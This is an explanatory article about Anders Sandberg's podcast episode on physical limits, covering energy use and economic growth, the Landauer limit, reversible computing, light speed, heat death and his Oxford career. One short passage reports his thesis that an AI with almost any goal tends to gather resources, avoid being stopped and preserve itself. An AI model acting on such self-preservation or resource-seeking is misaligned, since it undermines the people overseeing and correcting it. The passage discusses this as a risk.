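# Anders Sandberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast: physical limits and the long-term future

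## What is the episode, and who is speaking?

*Physical limits and the long-term future (with Anders Sandberg)* is Episode 223 of the podcast *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*. It is a conversation with the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg about what the laws of physics allow an economy, a computer or a civilisation to do. The episode is dated 15 August 2024 in the podcast's archive, which has a full transcript, but some podcast feeds show 14 August. It runs for about 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to the audio service Mofibo.

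Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur, interviews one guest at length on Clearer Thinking, whose tagline is "the podcast about ideas that matter". He gives several of the physics explanations in this episode himself and asks Sandberg to correct any mistakes. His next guest was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had been Sandberg's director at Oxford for most of two decades.

### Sandberg's career

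Sandberg's first field was computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical models of nerve cells. His doctorate, from Stockholm University in 2003, is formally in computer science. The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*, a curriculum vitae, gives the thesis title as "Bayesian Attractor Neural Network Models of Memory". In an attractor network, a memory is a pattern of activity that the network settles into when it receives a fragment of that pattern. Sandberg draws on this training once in the episode, to explain why a physical theory flexible enough to fit any universe is a poor theory. He recalls that he could make his models as complicated as he liked by adding parameters, and that he only felt good about a model if it had fewer parameters than results.

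*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), by the journalist Tom Ough, describes how Sandberg came to Oxford. He and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. In 2005 Bostrom used money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin to found the Future of Humanity Institute, a small group at Oxford for research on humanity's long-run prospects. Sandberg was among the first hires and started in January 2006. His Oxford CV lists him at the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until 2007. Both can be true, since the groups shared offices and a project on the ethics of human enhancement.

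His papers from those years cover many subjects. With Bostrom he wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the still hypothetical copying of a human brain into software. He worked on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe so large and old shows no sign of other civilisations, and he once calculated what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries. A 2010 paper with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand is more relevant to the podcast. If physicists put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the planet at one in a billion, the chance that their argument contains a mistake is far larger, so the published figure is a poor guide to the real danger. Arguments from physical limits face the same difficulty. Greenberg asks how much of this thinking is speculation, and Sandberg grants that people have been wrong about the laws of nature before.

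The episode's subject comes most directly from Sandberg's last project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a programme called "Grand Futures" that tried to establish rigorous limits on what future intelligence can achieve. He describes the programme in the institute's official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he wrote. A book, also called *Grand Futures*, grew alongside the programme.

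The Future of Humanity Institute had been closed for four months when Sandberg spoke to Greenberg. It had reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best example is a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

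Ough also heard complaints about the institute. Its staff bought a SIM card for a visitor, forgot to cancel it and left the faculty with the monthly bills. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email containing a racist claim about intelligence, and the university suspended him while it investigated. That August a university representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford's public statement mentions only a review of how best to organise research. It is hard to apportion blame from these accounts, and Sandberg warns that his own history is not unbiased.

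He moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Its profile of him, *Anders Sandberg*, lists the very long-term future and "low-probability high-impact risks" among his interests. He belongs to the institute's Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, as the interview series unNatural Selection also notes in *Neurotech*. Deep Dive's *What's Next for Humanity?*, the notice for a talk in Barcelona on 9 December 2026, lists the institute as his current employer.

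### The order of the conversation

Greenberg opens by proposing a topic that sounds boring, global energy and GDP, to see whether Sandberg can make it interesting. Sandberg is working on a paper about it with his colleague Karim Jebari. In discussing whether an economy can keep growing without using more energy, Sandberg talks about light bulbs, flying cars and why wounds heal slowly, then turns to computers. He introduces the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, and the idea of machines that avoid this energy use by never erasing anything. This discussion takes up about a quarter of the transcript.

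After a break, Greenberg asks which other limits Sandberg relies on when he thinks about the distant future. Sandberg names the speed of light, the second law of thermodynamics and the conservation of energy. They discuss these in order but often digress. The speed of light leads them to wormholes, then to whether particles pop in and out of empty space, and then to whether a theory that predicts well has to be true. Between the second law and the conservation of energy, they discuss how to explain physics to people who don't know the mathematics, and how much philosophers rely on intuition. The main interview ends with how a civilisation that has outlived the stars could get energy from black holes.

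Seven quick questions fill roughly the last tenth of the episode. They cover the odds that aliens exist, the Fermi paradox, suffering risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far), whether a civilisation can be virtuous, AI alignment, the spread of life between worlds, and hopes for the next ten or twenty years. Sandberg hopes humanity will make better backups of its culture in that time.

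### Entropy and the second law

Both the cost of computing and the fate of the universe depend on the second law of thermodynamics, which Greenberg explains with a cup of coffee. When milk is stirred in, the molecules can be arranged in an immense number of ways. In almost all of them the milk is spread evenly, and in very few it forms a pattern such as a flower. If stirring makes every arrangement about equally likely, the milk will almost certainly end up mixed. Sandberg summarises the law by saying that the world moves towards more probable states.

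Entropy puts a number on this. Take a rough description of the cup, such as "evenly mixed", and let W be the number of exact arrangements that fit it. The entropy is then

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that sets the units. With a logarithm to base two and no constant, the same count comes out in bits. It is then the number of yes-or-no answers that someone who knew only "evenly mixed" would still need in order to pin down every molecule. This is why physicists can speak of entropy both as disorder and as missing information. According to the second law, the entropy of a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, tends not to fall.

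The word "tends" matters for small systems but hardly at all for large ones. Sandberg complains that textbook diagrams, with a handful of objects moving between boxes, give the wrong feel for the numbers, because a cup of coffee holds something like 10²⁴ molecules. If each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a container, the chance of finding all N of them on the left is 1 in 2ᴺ. For ten molecules that is 1 in 1,024, so a patient observer would see it happen. For a hundred it is about 1 in 10³⁰, and for 10²⁴ it is 1 in a number with about 3 × 10²³ digits. Sandberg observes that even a chessboard is big enough to show the effect. The 32 pieces can be arranged on the 64 squares in more than 10⁴² distinguishable ways, so shuffling them at random is extremely unlikely to restore the opening position.

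Greenberg adds a story that he tentatively attributes to the physicist Richard Feynman. A lecturer tells his audience about an amazing coincidence. He passed a car with a certain licence plate on the way in, and he reads out a meaningless string of letters and digits. Any given plate is as improbable as any other. Similarly, one exact flower in the milk is no less likely than one exact mixed arrangement, and flowers are rare only because so few arrangements count as flowers. Sandberg says people single out the orderly cases for practical reasons. Someone who shelves books alphabetically can find them again, and a microchip with its atoms in random places doesn't work.

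The two men agree that the law is, in a sense, trivial, which goes a little too far. Applied backwards in time, the same counting argument implies that the coffee was almost certainly mixed a minute ago as well, which is false because someone had only just poured the milk. Counting arrangements explains rising entropy only if the system started in an improbable state. Pouring the milk creates that state in the coffee, but for the universe as a whole, physicists have to assume a beginning of very low entropy, and why it began that way is an open question.

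Sandberg is more critical of people who stretch the second law of thermodynamics to cover history. He recalls the historian Henry Adams, who argued that civilisation must decay because entropy always increases, and the writer Jeremy Rifkin, who promoted a supposed "fourth law" under which material disorder must always grow. Both overlooked that entropy has to increase only in a closed system. The Earth takes in sunlight and radiates waste heat, which carries entropy into space. As long as that flow continues, plants and people can build up order at the surface. Sandberg says they can do so "as much as you want", which is loose because the size of the flow limits how fast they can do it, but his objection to Adams and Rifkin still holds.

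### The rubber sheet

These misreadings lead Greenberg to ask how anyone should simplify physics for a lay audience. Sandberg tries several explanations, notices which ones make him cringe, and watches where listeners go wrong afterwards. His cautionary example is the rubber sheet used to illustrate general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In that theory, mass curves spacetime, and the curvature guides how things move. Television presenters like to put a bowling ball on a stretched sheet and roll a marble past it. The ball makes a dent, and the marble circles it.

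The ball dents the sheet only because ordinary gravity pulls it down, so the demonstration uses gravity to explain gravity. It also leads viewers to picture spacetime as a material. On Physics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site that Sandberg is fond of, people ask what happens if the sheet is made of something else, and a few go on to design anti-gravity devices. He could have added that the sheet leaves out time. For slow objects such as planets and falling apples, nearly all gravity comes from mass changing the rate at which time passes, and a dent cannot show that.

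Greenberg thinks that when a vivid picture is made for one feature of a theory, people are tempted to infer all the other features from it. Sandberg regrets the loss because he thinks the sheet is a great first step. Problems with an analogy may appear only several steps into a listener's reasoning, so he wants to test an analogy on many people before trusting it.

### What the episode leaves out

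Listeners who know Sandberg by reputation may be surprised that neither he nor the host mentions transhumanism, the movement through which he met Bostrom.

Existential risk, the subject that made the Future of Humanity Institute famous, barely comes up in the episode, and the phrase appears only in the biographical note above the transcript. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. That potential could be lost even if people survive, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Extinction comes up briefly as a comparison for how bad suffering might be, and Sandberg's remarks on archives and on sending microbes to other planets are partly about the possibility of a disaster on Earth.

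AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The episode has one question about it, on what it has in common with keeping companies and societies safe. In his answer, Sandberg mentions a book in progress on law and AI, and he assumes that a powerful system with the wrong goals is dangerous. He explains why in a Swedish essay from November 2026, *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), where he describes a thesis that developed in discussions he joined in the 1990s and later at Oxford. According to the thesis, an AI could have almost any goal, and whatever the goal is, it usually helps to gather resources, avoid being stopped and stay in existence. Most goals end badly for people if a capable enough system pursues them far enough.

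Sandberg also discusses AI in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* and, in Swedish, in IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026). The host of the Swedish podcast presents him as someone who thinks the problems are solvable.

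## How much energy do an economy and its computers need?

Sandberg divides the economy into a physical part and services. The physical part consists of extracting raw materials, making goods, transporting goods and people, and recycling waste. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for much of this. Mining, recycling and desalinating seawater all sort atoms, which lowers entropy and therefore always requires energy. Services make up most of a modern economy, and Sandberg finds it much less obvious that they need energy, since a computer draws about the same power whether the idea on the spreadsheet is big or small.

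Few processes run near the minimum energy that physics allows. Desalination is one of the closer ones. If half the seawater is turned into fresh water, the minimum is about one kilowatt-hour per cubic metre of fresh water, and good plants use about three. Computers use far more than their minimum, and Sandberg thinks most services do too. He is therefore "rather optimistic" about decoupling, which means economic growth without matching growth in energy use.

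The chipmaker TSMC used about 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, far more than a steelworks takes from the grid. This casts doubt on one of Sandberg's examples, his bet that TSMC's factories in Taiwan draw less power than an ordinary steelworks. But TSMC's chips also sell for far more than a steelworks' output, and decoupling depends on energy use per unit of value.

### Decoupling so far

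Decoupling can be relative, with energy use growing more slowly than GDP, or absolute, with energy use falling while GDP rises. The world has achieved only relative decoupling. Since 1900 its energy demand has grown 15 times and its GDP 34 times, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy productivity*. Energy use per unit of GDP has therefore fallen by more than half, but by an average of well under 1 per cent a year.

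Some rich countries have done better. Ritchie (2021), in *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use*, showed that Sweden's GDP per head had risen substantially since 1995 while its energy use per head had barely changed. In Britain, Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, energy use stayed flat or fell. Moving factories abroad doesn't fully explain this, because in many of these countries energy use has levelled off or fallen even after counting the energy that goes into imports.

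An economy can grow without using more energy only while GDP per unit of energy rises at least as fast as GDP. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026) found that this ratio has grown along a straight line in advanced economies for three decades, which means the percentage gain shrinks each year. If that continues and GDP keeps growing by a fixed percentage, GDP will eventually grow faster than the ratio, and energy use will start to climb again.

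*From twin transition to twice the burden?* (Hambye-Verbrugghen, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 industries in 31 high-income countries from 1971 to 2019. It splits the change in each industry's energy use into growth in output, better conversion of energy into useful work, and more economic value from each unit of that work. At the median, output grew to 4.2 times its starting level and energy use to only 1.07 times. The average for energy use is much higher, at 3.8 times, but a few extreme cases pull it up, such as South Korean machinery, whose output grew more than 5,000-fold.

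Their results for services are awkward for Sandberg. Commercial and public services grew ninefold at the median and did well on value per unit of useful work, but they didn't get better at converting energy into work, and their energy use rose sharply. The most digital industries grew fastest and had some of the largest increases in energy use. The analysis shows that an industry can deal mostly in information and still use a lot more energy as it grows, but Hambye-Verbrugghen and colleagues stress that it is descriptive, so it can't show that computers caused the increase.

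### Cheaper light, more light

Sandberg suspects that efficiency savings disappear because people respond by using more. When people replaced incandescent bulbs with LEDs, for example, many began leaving the lights on. He calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Sandberg uses the term a little loosely. People nearly always use more of something when it gets cheaper, but the paradox arises only if the extra use exceeds the whole saving. An LED needs roughly a sixth of the electricity of an old bulb, so lights would have to stay on more than six times as long for the switch to raise consumption. In computing, extra use has easily exceeded the savings, and Sandberg considers this the "virtuous" version because people found wonderful things to do with cheap computation.

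In *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026) extend the idea to the whole world economy. New energy sources and materials have mostly added to old ones instead of replacing them. In their data, total consumption of every energy source and material has risen over time, except for sheep's wool, asbestos and mercury. Efficiency and total use have risen together. They attribute this pattern to industries that depend on one another's materials, and to trade, finance and market power.

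The correlation doesn't prove that efficiency causes consumption, since population and incomes were rising throughout. Oman and colleagues acknowledge that the twentieth century's growth may not recur, and they say their paradox is not an economic "law". The paradox is compatible with Ritchie's national figures, because Sweden's energy use can stay steady while the world total rises. But it weakens any argument that efficiency will reduce the total on its own.

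### Hall and the flying car

The nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall raises a more radical worry in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* Energy use per head and GDP per head rose together from the Second World War until the oil crisis. (Sandberg puts the crisis in 1971 or 1972; it began in October 1973.) Energy use per head then went flat, while GDP kept rising but productivity grew more slowly. Hall thinks this happened because engineers stopped looking for better ways to produce energy and began trying to save it, while nuclear power ran into political trouble. *How is progress correlated with energy intensity?*, a reader's question on the Progress Forum, quotes Hall as adding that the technologies that most disappointed the hopes of the 1960s were the ones that needed the most energy. Computing needed little energy and kept advancing.

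Sandberg is sceptical. He accepts that many industrial processes would work much better with more energy, but he can't imagine a marketing office producing ten times better advertisements with ten times the power. The timing is also ambiguous, since an economy that slows for other reasons will buy less energy.

*Decoupling economic growth from energy use* (Bergmann and Kalkuhl, 2025) partly supports Hall. In its mathematical model, more expensive energy slows growth because it makes inventing new products less rewarding. That is a reason to regret expensive energy, but not to blame efficiency. The evidence on efficiency goes against him, as Hambye-Verbrugghen and colleagues cite several studies in which better conversion of energy into useful work is fundamental to explaining productivity growth. Computing is also an odd exception for Hall to choose, because much of its progress came from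 cutting the energy that each operation takes.

How much energy an economy needs may depend on how rich the country is. *Energy and Economic Growth* (2025) summarizes a study by Tran and colleagues of 26 mostly wealthy countries from 1971 to 2014. The study found that below a GDP of about $48,000 per head, changes in energy use helped predict later changes in GDP. This doesn't prove that energy use caused the changes in GDP, but a threshold would fit Sandberg's guess that the link between the two weakens as an economy moves from making aluminium to making software.

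Sandberg says he is "not certain about this at all", and tells Greenberg to invite him back when he has worked it out. His paper with Karim Jebari does not appear to have been published by December 2026. Jebari's undated staff page lists a book on the climate crisis and projects on AI, aliens and terraforming, but nothing on energy and growth.

In Bergmann and Kalkuhl's model, growth comes from inventing new kinds of product, and every machine needs energy to run. Growth can continue for ever on a limited energy supply if new products need less and less energy, however slowly the requirement falls. In a simplified case where each new product needs 1 per cent less energy than the one before, an endless series of products needs only 100 times as much energy as the first. But if every new product needs at least some minimum amount of energy, however small, the total energy needed rises without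 limit, so growth must eventually stop. Physics seems to set such a minimum for an economy that deals in information.

### The price of an erased bit

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Sandberg calls it his favourite link between physics and civilisation. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer established it in 1961, and it follows from the entropy formula, S = k ln W.

Suppose a register holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 1 whatever it held. Before the reset there were two possible states, so the register's entropy was k ln 2. Afterwards there is one, and its entropy is zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the register lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. The least energy that erasing one bit can cost is therefore

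E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 joules, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Sandberg thinks people who doubt the limit are wrong. He says experiments that seem to beat it are usually a kind of magic trick, with some of the energy used elsewhere in the laboratory. A 2012 experiment supports him directly. Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a microscopic bead in a laser trap as a one-bit memory, and found that the heat from erasing it approached Landauer's limit as they erased it more slowly.

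Today's chips use far more energy than the limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. It works at −269°C (about 4 kelvin), where the limit is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules. If the million-fold figure refers to energy per bit, a chip today uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per bit, or about 70,000 times the limit at room temperature.

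Cooling the computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasure at 4 kelvin takes about 72 times less energy than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the total energy use by 72, because it has to pump the heat out to a warm room. With refrigeration included, the superconducting bit would still use at least five times the room-temperature limit, and its advantage over today's chips would fall from a factor of a million to about 14,000. Real refrigerators use considerably more energy than a perfect one.

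An economy that consisted only of computing and grew at 2 per cent a year on constant power would use up a 70,000-fold gain in energy efficiency in about 560 years. Conventional engineering is still making progress. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's latest chip technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor. Twenty-one gains of 70 per cent would provide the full 70,000-fold improvement, but an ordinary chip would fail before the last of them because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits of such low energy.

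### Computing without erasing

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Sandberg corrects Greenberg's description of it as the energy needed to flip a bit. In principle, flipping a bit, as a NOT gate does, requires no energy, because a second flip restores the original. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. If all four inputs are equally likely, the input carries two bits of information and the output only about 0.81. Losing the other 1.19 bits takes at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

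A reversible gate avoids this by keeping enough extra information to recover the inputs. Sandberg describes one with three inputs, in which the first decides whether the other two change places, and credits it to the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. This controlled swap is actually Edward Fredkin's gate. Toffoli's flips the third bit if the first two are both 1. The slip is an easy one to make, since the two men published together on reversible logic. Either gate can do the work of an AND. With Fredkin's, the third input is set to 0, and the answer appears in the third output:

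| Inputs A and B | AND gate | Fredkin gate, given A, B and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, **0** |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, **0** |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, **0** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, **1** |

Every row in the last column is different, so the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. The drawback is that the computation leaves extra bits behind. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer considered a machine that recorded every step, but decided the idea was a dead end because the records would soon fill its memory. Erasing them would use the energy the machine was meant to save.

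Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. The computer first runs the program forwards with reversible gates, keeping all the leftover bits. Next it copies the answer into a blank part of memory. This erases nothing, because the blank bits were known to be 0 and the original is still there. Then it runs the program backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value. The computer ends up with the input, the answer and a clean workspace. A calculation with a billion steps and a 64-bit answer uses up 64 blank bits, and in principle the billion steps in between need no energy. The method takes longer, because the machine does everything twice, and it needs extra memory while it runs.

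Even a perfect reversible computer needs energy to correct errors. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the computer has to turn the damaged state back into the correct one. Several damaged states lead to the same correct state, so the repair loses information, just as an AND gate does, unless the computer keeps a record of the error. Clearing that record takes energy. If one bit in a million flips between checks, each check must dispose of about 0.00002 bits of information for every bit in memory. That is a tiny amount, but the checks have to continue for as long as the computer runs. Sandberg expects error correction to use the most energy in the long run, once everything else is reversible.

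That assumes the computer runs very slowly. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how much heat a reversible computer must still give off, and found that it rises with speed. Sandberg makes the same point with biology. Living cells contain almost reversible molecular machines, but an apple seed takes years to produce apples.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

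Sandberg said he didn't know whether reversible computers would save energy any time soon. A year later, in August 2025, Vaire Computing, a London company Earley co-founded, tested a chip called Ice River. It used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Besides using reversible logic, Ice River changes its voltages gradually, so that energy moves back and forth between the circuit and an on-chip power supply. In an ordinary chip, the voltages change abruptly and all the energy turns into heat.

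Vaire had suggested a larger saving that May, when it said early tests of components showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn 2025). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, which only store charge, and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is energy use without recovery divided by energy use with it, the capacitors saved 44 per cent and the adder 29 per cent. The adder's figure matches the Science News report and is the better guide, because adding is actual computation. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the first chip's logic simple to concentrate on the power supply, and that its second chip would focus on the logic. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept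 in April 2026.

A 30 per cent saving is smaller than the one IBM expects from its next conventional process, but gradual switching has more room to improve. The main obstacle is that it saves energy by running more slowly. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four, while *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, describes a roughly one-for-one trade between energy and speed. These can both be right, because a chip running at half the speed uses half the energy per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so its power consumption falls to a quarter. Two slow chips then do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity, but the second chip adds to the cost. AI suits this arrangement because its work splits easily across many processors.

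Superconducting circuits might recover far more. A design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, not counting the energy used for refrigeration. Vaire believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University who called Ice River "quite exciting", told Science News that the technology will take a long time to become mainstream.

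### GPT-3 and the steel bridge

Sandberg thinks some of the alarm about AI's energy use is overblown. He says that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about as much energy as making a 30-foot steel bridge, and that nobody complains that railway bridges damage the climate.

David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Steelmaking uses about 21 gigajoules, or nearly 6 megawatt-hours, per tonne, so the same energy would make about 220 tonnes of steel. A 30-foot bridge containing that much steel would weigh roughly as much per metre as the Forth Bridge in Scotland, so an ordinary 30-foot span is too small a comparison, perhaps by a factor of ten. Sandberg's conclusion still holds after this correction, at least for GPT-3, because the world's steelmakers produce 220 tonnes about every four seconds.

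The comparison is a poor guide to AI's overall energy use because it covers only one training run of an early model. At full power, a data centre with 946 megawatts of computing equipment would use in about 82 minutes as much energy as it took to train GPT-3. In a year it would use enough to make 1.4 million tonnes of steel.

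## What can the laws of physics tell us about the far future?

Sandberg looks for limits that hold for every technology, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. For example, if nothing can travel faster than light, a message to a star ten light-years away will always take at least ten years. Similarly, the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so dividing the total energy in a region of space by that minimum gives the largest number of bits that anyone there can erase.

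Past laws of nature have often proved wrong, so Sandberg expects some nasty surprises. But he thinks known limits are a good starting point because several look very unlikely to go away. An older case suggests that surprises may come from undiscovered phenomena even when a known law holds. In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin used the conservation of energy to estimate that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. The true figure is about 4.6 billion. Energy conservation was sound, but Kelvin didn't account for nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

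### Grand Futures

Sandberg began his book on physical limits in November 2016, during a hailstorm on a Dutch beach. A leadership school had sent him there to think about his vision. Friends persuaded him to cut the first third, which was about how to solve all the world's problems. When he discussed the book with the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2023, the draft was still 1,400 pages long and many sections were unfinished.

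One calculation concerns the shield of a fast interstellar probe. Chemical bonds limit the strength of any shield made of ordinary matter, and above a certain speed a grain of dust hits with more energy than those bonds can withstand. Another concerns a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output. Sandberg dropped one design because its cooling system needed 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen, far more than all the planets contain.

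A long chapter of Sandberg's book covers ways physics might be wrong. A small error in general relativity would matter little, since black holes would probably still exist. An error in the Landauer limit would damage many of his arguments, and faster-than-light travel would upset nearly everything. He told 80,000 Hours that he was getting tired of the book, which he took as a good sign, and that he wanted to finish it before somebody discovered what dark matter is. The book does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

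The laws of physics limit what a civilisation can do, but they don't determine whether it will reach those limits. Sandberg worked out how to rearrange a galaxy by nudging its stars with reflective foil, then wondered whether any society could keep such a project going. When he fitted curves to data on past civilisations, he found that their risk of collapse stayed roughly constant as they aged. At a constant risk, even a society with a half-life of a million years would have only about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of lasting a billion years. He proposes having several civilisations, so that the survivors can resettle territory the others lose.

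### The speed of light

Sandberg gives about 99 per cent odds that the speed of light is a true limit. Greenberg suggests explaining the limit through energy, since the faster a spacecraft goes, the more energy it needs to speed up further. Sandberg likes this explanation but finds it somewhat misleading, because it doesn't rule out particles that start out faster than light. The deeper reason involves cause and effect.

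According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose someone on Earth sends an instantaneous message to a friend ten light-years away. As it arrives, a spaceship passes the friend, heading away from Earth at half the speed of light. By the ship's clocks, the message arrived before anyone sent it. If the crew relay it to Earth with a signal that is instantaneous by those clocks, the copy reaches Earth five years before the sender wrote the original. In general, the copy arrives early by vL/c², where v is the ship's speed, L the distance and c the speed of light. Signals of any speed above that of light can also produce an early arrival if the ship is fast enough.

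Many physicists take this result as proof that faster-than-light signals are impossible, but Sandberg thinks the universe might be that strange. Wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through curved space, could create the same loops, and Stephen Hawking's conjecture that the laws of physics always prevent such loops remains unproven. Sandberg also mentions that quantum mechanics makes the positions of particles slightly indefinite. This is a weaker reason for doubt, since in standard quantum field theory that indefiniteness doesn't allow faster-than-light signals.

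The light-speed limit matters because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that a civilisation spreading at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, 36 times as much as one spreading at half light speed. About 85 per cent of that matter is dark matter, which may be impossible to build with. In roughly 100 billion years, our group of galaxies will be cut off from all others.

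### Heat death

Nineteenth-century physicists realised that the second law of thermodynamics might imply an end to everything. Once all energy has spread out evenly and everything is at the same temperature, no engine can run. Sandberg counts this "heat death" among the ideas that made civilisation more mature, because it described an end of the world that was not religious and was very far off.

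Henry Adams and Jeremy Rifkin forgot that the Earth sheds entropy into space, at a rate of roughly 5 × 10³⁷ bits a second. The universe as a whole has no colder surroundings to shed it into. Its background radiation, left over from the Big Bang, is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as space expands. Sandberg and his co-authors expect the cooling to stop after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because accelerating expansion produces a very faint glow. This minimum matters because if the temperature fell to zero, erasing a bit would take no energy, and a fixed stock of energy could allow unlimited erasures.

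Matter won't last forever either. The physicist Freeman Dyson showed that over about 10⁶⁵ years even a rock flows like a liquid, because its atoms tunnel past one another. Sandberg found a stranger result on the mathematician John Baez's blog, that even atoms eventually lose their electrons. Systems at a fixed temperature tend to settle into the state with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. An atom has less energy when its electrons are bound to it, but a free electron in a vast, empty universe has so many places to be that the gain in entropy outweighs the difference in energy.

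### Why energy is conserved, and where it isn't

The mathematician Emmy Noether explained conservation of energy in the early twentieth century. Her theorem links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, angular momentum because they are the same in every direction, and energy because they are the same at all times.

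A ball of mass m moving along a line shows how this works. Its energy is E = ½mv² + V, where v is its speed and V its potential energy, which depends on its position x and might also depend on the time t. The energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(ma + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t,

where a is the ball's acceleration. Newton's second law makes the bracket zero, because the force ma equals −∂V/∂x. Only the last term remains, and it is zero if the law of force doesn't change with time. If gravity were weaker on Mondays, a power company could pump water uphill every Monday and make a profit by letting it down on Tuesday.

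An expanding universe changes over time, so the theorem no longer guarantees that its total energy stays constant. Expansion stretches the wavelength of light, and longer waves carry less energy. The background radiation has stretched about 1,100-fold since it was released, and each of its photons has lost 99.9 per cent of its energy. Sandberg says that energy "just disappears". Some physicists say instead that it goes into the gravitational field, but general relativity has no agreed way to add up the energy of the whole universe. Energy is still conserved within a laboratory or a solar system. Matter at rest also keeps its mass-energy, the energy equivalent of its mass, so a civilisation that wants to save energy for later should store it as matter rather than light.

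### How much energy is in the Sun?

The Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules by E = mc². Fusing hydrogen into helium converts 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. The Sun is only about 70 per cent hydrogen, but fusing everything in it as far as iron would still release roughly 0.7 per cent of its total mass as energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun, left to itself, radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime.

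Erasing a bit at the temperature of today's background radiation takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026). That converts the Sun's energy into computation:

| Source of energy | Share of the Sun's mass | Joules | Bits erasable at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight over the Sun's lifetime | 0.07% | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁶⁶ |
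| Fusing the whole Sun | 0.7% | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10⁶⁷ |
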